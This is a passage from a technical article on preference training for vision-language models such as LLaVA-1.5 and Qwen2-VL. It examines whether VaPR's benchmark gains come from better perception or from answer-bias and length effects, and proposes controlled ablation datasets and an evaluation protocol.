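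"Yes" is the correct answer to half of POPE's questions, so the original LLaVA already leaned towards "No" there, while on NaturalBench it leaned towards "Yes". A further shift towards "No" would raise its NaturalBench score and lower its POPE score. LLaVA-1.5 7B's scores changed in this way after training on VaPR, rising from 12.7 to 14.5 on NaturalBench and falling from 85.9 to 85.4 on POPE. Qwen2-VL 2B improved on both, which is harder to explain by a shift alone.

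A developer could decide between the explanations by calculating $d'$ and $c$ on both benchmarks before and after training. Better perception raises $d'$, whereas a change in how readily the model says "Yes" affects only $c$. Lee's method provides a second check. If the original model matches VaPR's scores once it says "Yes" as often as VaPR does, training has not improved its perception on those questions.

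### What the comparison between datasets leaves open

Wadhawan and colleagues also ran the ten benchmarks on models trained with the SIMA-style pairs, POVID and the 10,000-pair subset of VaPR. The table gives the mean relative change over all ten benchmarks and, in brackets, the mean over the seven that GPT-4 did not score. Both means are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | SIMA-style pairs | POVID | VaPR |
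|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | +0.6% (−0.6%) | +1.6% (+0.7%) | +5.5% (+2.3%) |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | −2.3% (−2.7%) | +0.9% (+0.7%) | +4.6% (+3.8%) |
| Qwen2-VL 2B | −1.0% (−0.8%) | 0.0% (−0.4%) | +3.0% (+1.2%) |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | −0.9% (−0.6%) | −0.5% (+0.1%) | +1.7% (+0.7%) |

VaPR gave the best average for every model, with or without GPT-4's scores, and used fewer pairs than POVID. Its lead is therefore not just due to how GPT-4 scores answers, but the comparison doesn't show that matching length and style caused the lead.

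POVID and VaPR also differ in almost everything else. They use different images and questions, and VaPR deliberately covers counting and spatial relations, which CV-Bench tests. VaPR balances "Yes" and "No" answers, and its errors are mostly small and plausible, while some of POVID's are absurd. The SIMA-style pairs allow a closer comparison because they have the same images and questions as the VaPR subset. However, their duplicates and wrong labels could explain the poor results without any length or style bias.

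#### The missing experiment

A direct test would keep the images, questions and errors the same and vary only length. The following five datasets would do this for the planes example. The longer versions include the phrase "that we are looking at here", which adds no claim about the picture.

| Dataset | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | What length reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | Four planes, 8 words | Six planes, 8 words | Nothing |
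| Rejected longer | Four planes, 8 words | Six planes, 14 words | The shorter answer is correct |
| Chosen longer | Four planes, 14 words | Six planes, 8 words | The longer answer is correct |
| Random side longer | Four planes, 8 or 14 words | Six planes, 14 or 8 words | Nothing |
| Length only | Four planes, 8 words | Four planes, 14 words | The label, with no error to learn from |

The fourth dataset matters most because its answers differ in length as much as those in the second and third, but length does not predict the label. If models trained on it do as well as those trained on matched pairs, differences in length do harm only when they predict the label. If they do worse, dissimilar answers are a problem even without a length bias. The last dataset shows which benchmark scores a model can raise by learning a length preference alone.

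To test style, the developer would replace the extra words with a different phrasing, such as "can be seen in the image". Further versions could make the longer answer correct in 60%, 70% or 80% of pairs, to show how strong a bias must be to do harm. Existing experiments are similar but don't isolate the cause. RLAIF-V's ablation changed both the author and the style of the chosen answers, and the subsets of UltraFeedback that Lu and colleagues used contained different pairs, all of them text-only.

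Training three times on each of the five datasets would take 15 runs of 10,000 pairs each, which is affordable for a model with 7 billion parameters. For VaPR, scoring the benchmarks with OpenAI's models cost about $800, more than generating the data, so relying mainly on tests with fixed answers would also save money.

### A short test protocol

1. Train at least three times with different random seeds, and test the original model with the same prompts and generation settings.
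2. Report every benchmark in points, including those that fell. Give separate averages for tests with fixed answers and tests that a judge scores.
3. For judge-scored tests, report the length and formatting of the answers before and after training. Correct the verdicts for length, and repeat the scoring with a second judge.
4. For descriptions, report both versions of CHAIR alongside recall, the number of different objects and the word count. Compare the trained model with the original one stopped early at the same recall.
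5. For yes-or-no questions, report $d'$ and $c$ on at least two benchmarks. Adding 0.5 to each count of "Yes" answers and 1 to the number of questions keeps $z$ finite if a model always gives the same answer.
6. Replace each image with an unrelated one and repeat the test. An improvement that remains does not come from the image.
7. Train one more model on pairs in which both answers are correct and differ only in the length or style that separates chosen from rejected answers in the main dataset. Any gain that this model shares is probably due to its way of writing.
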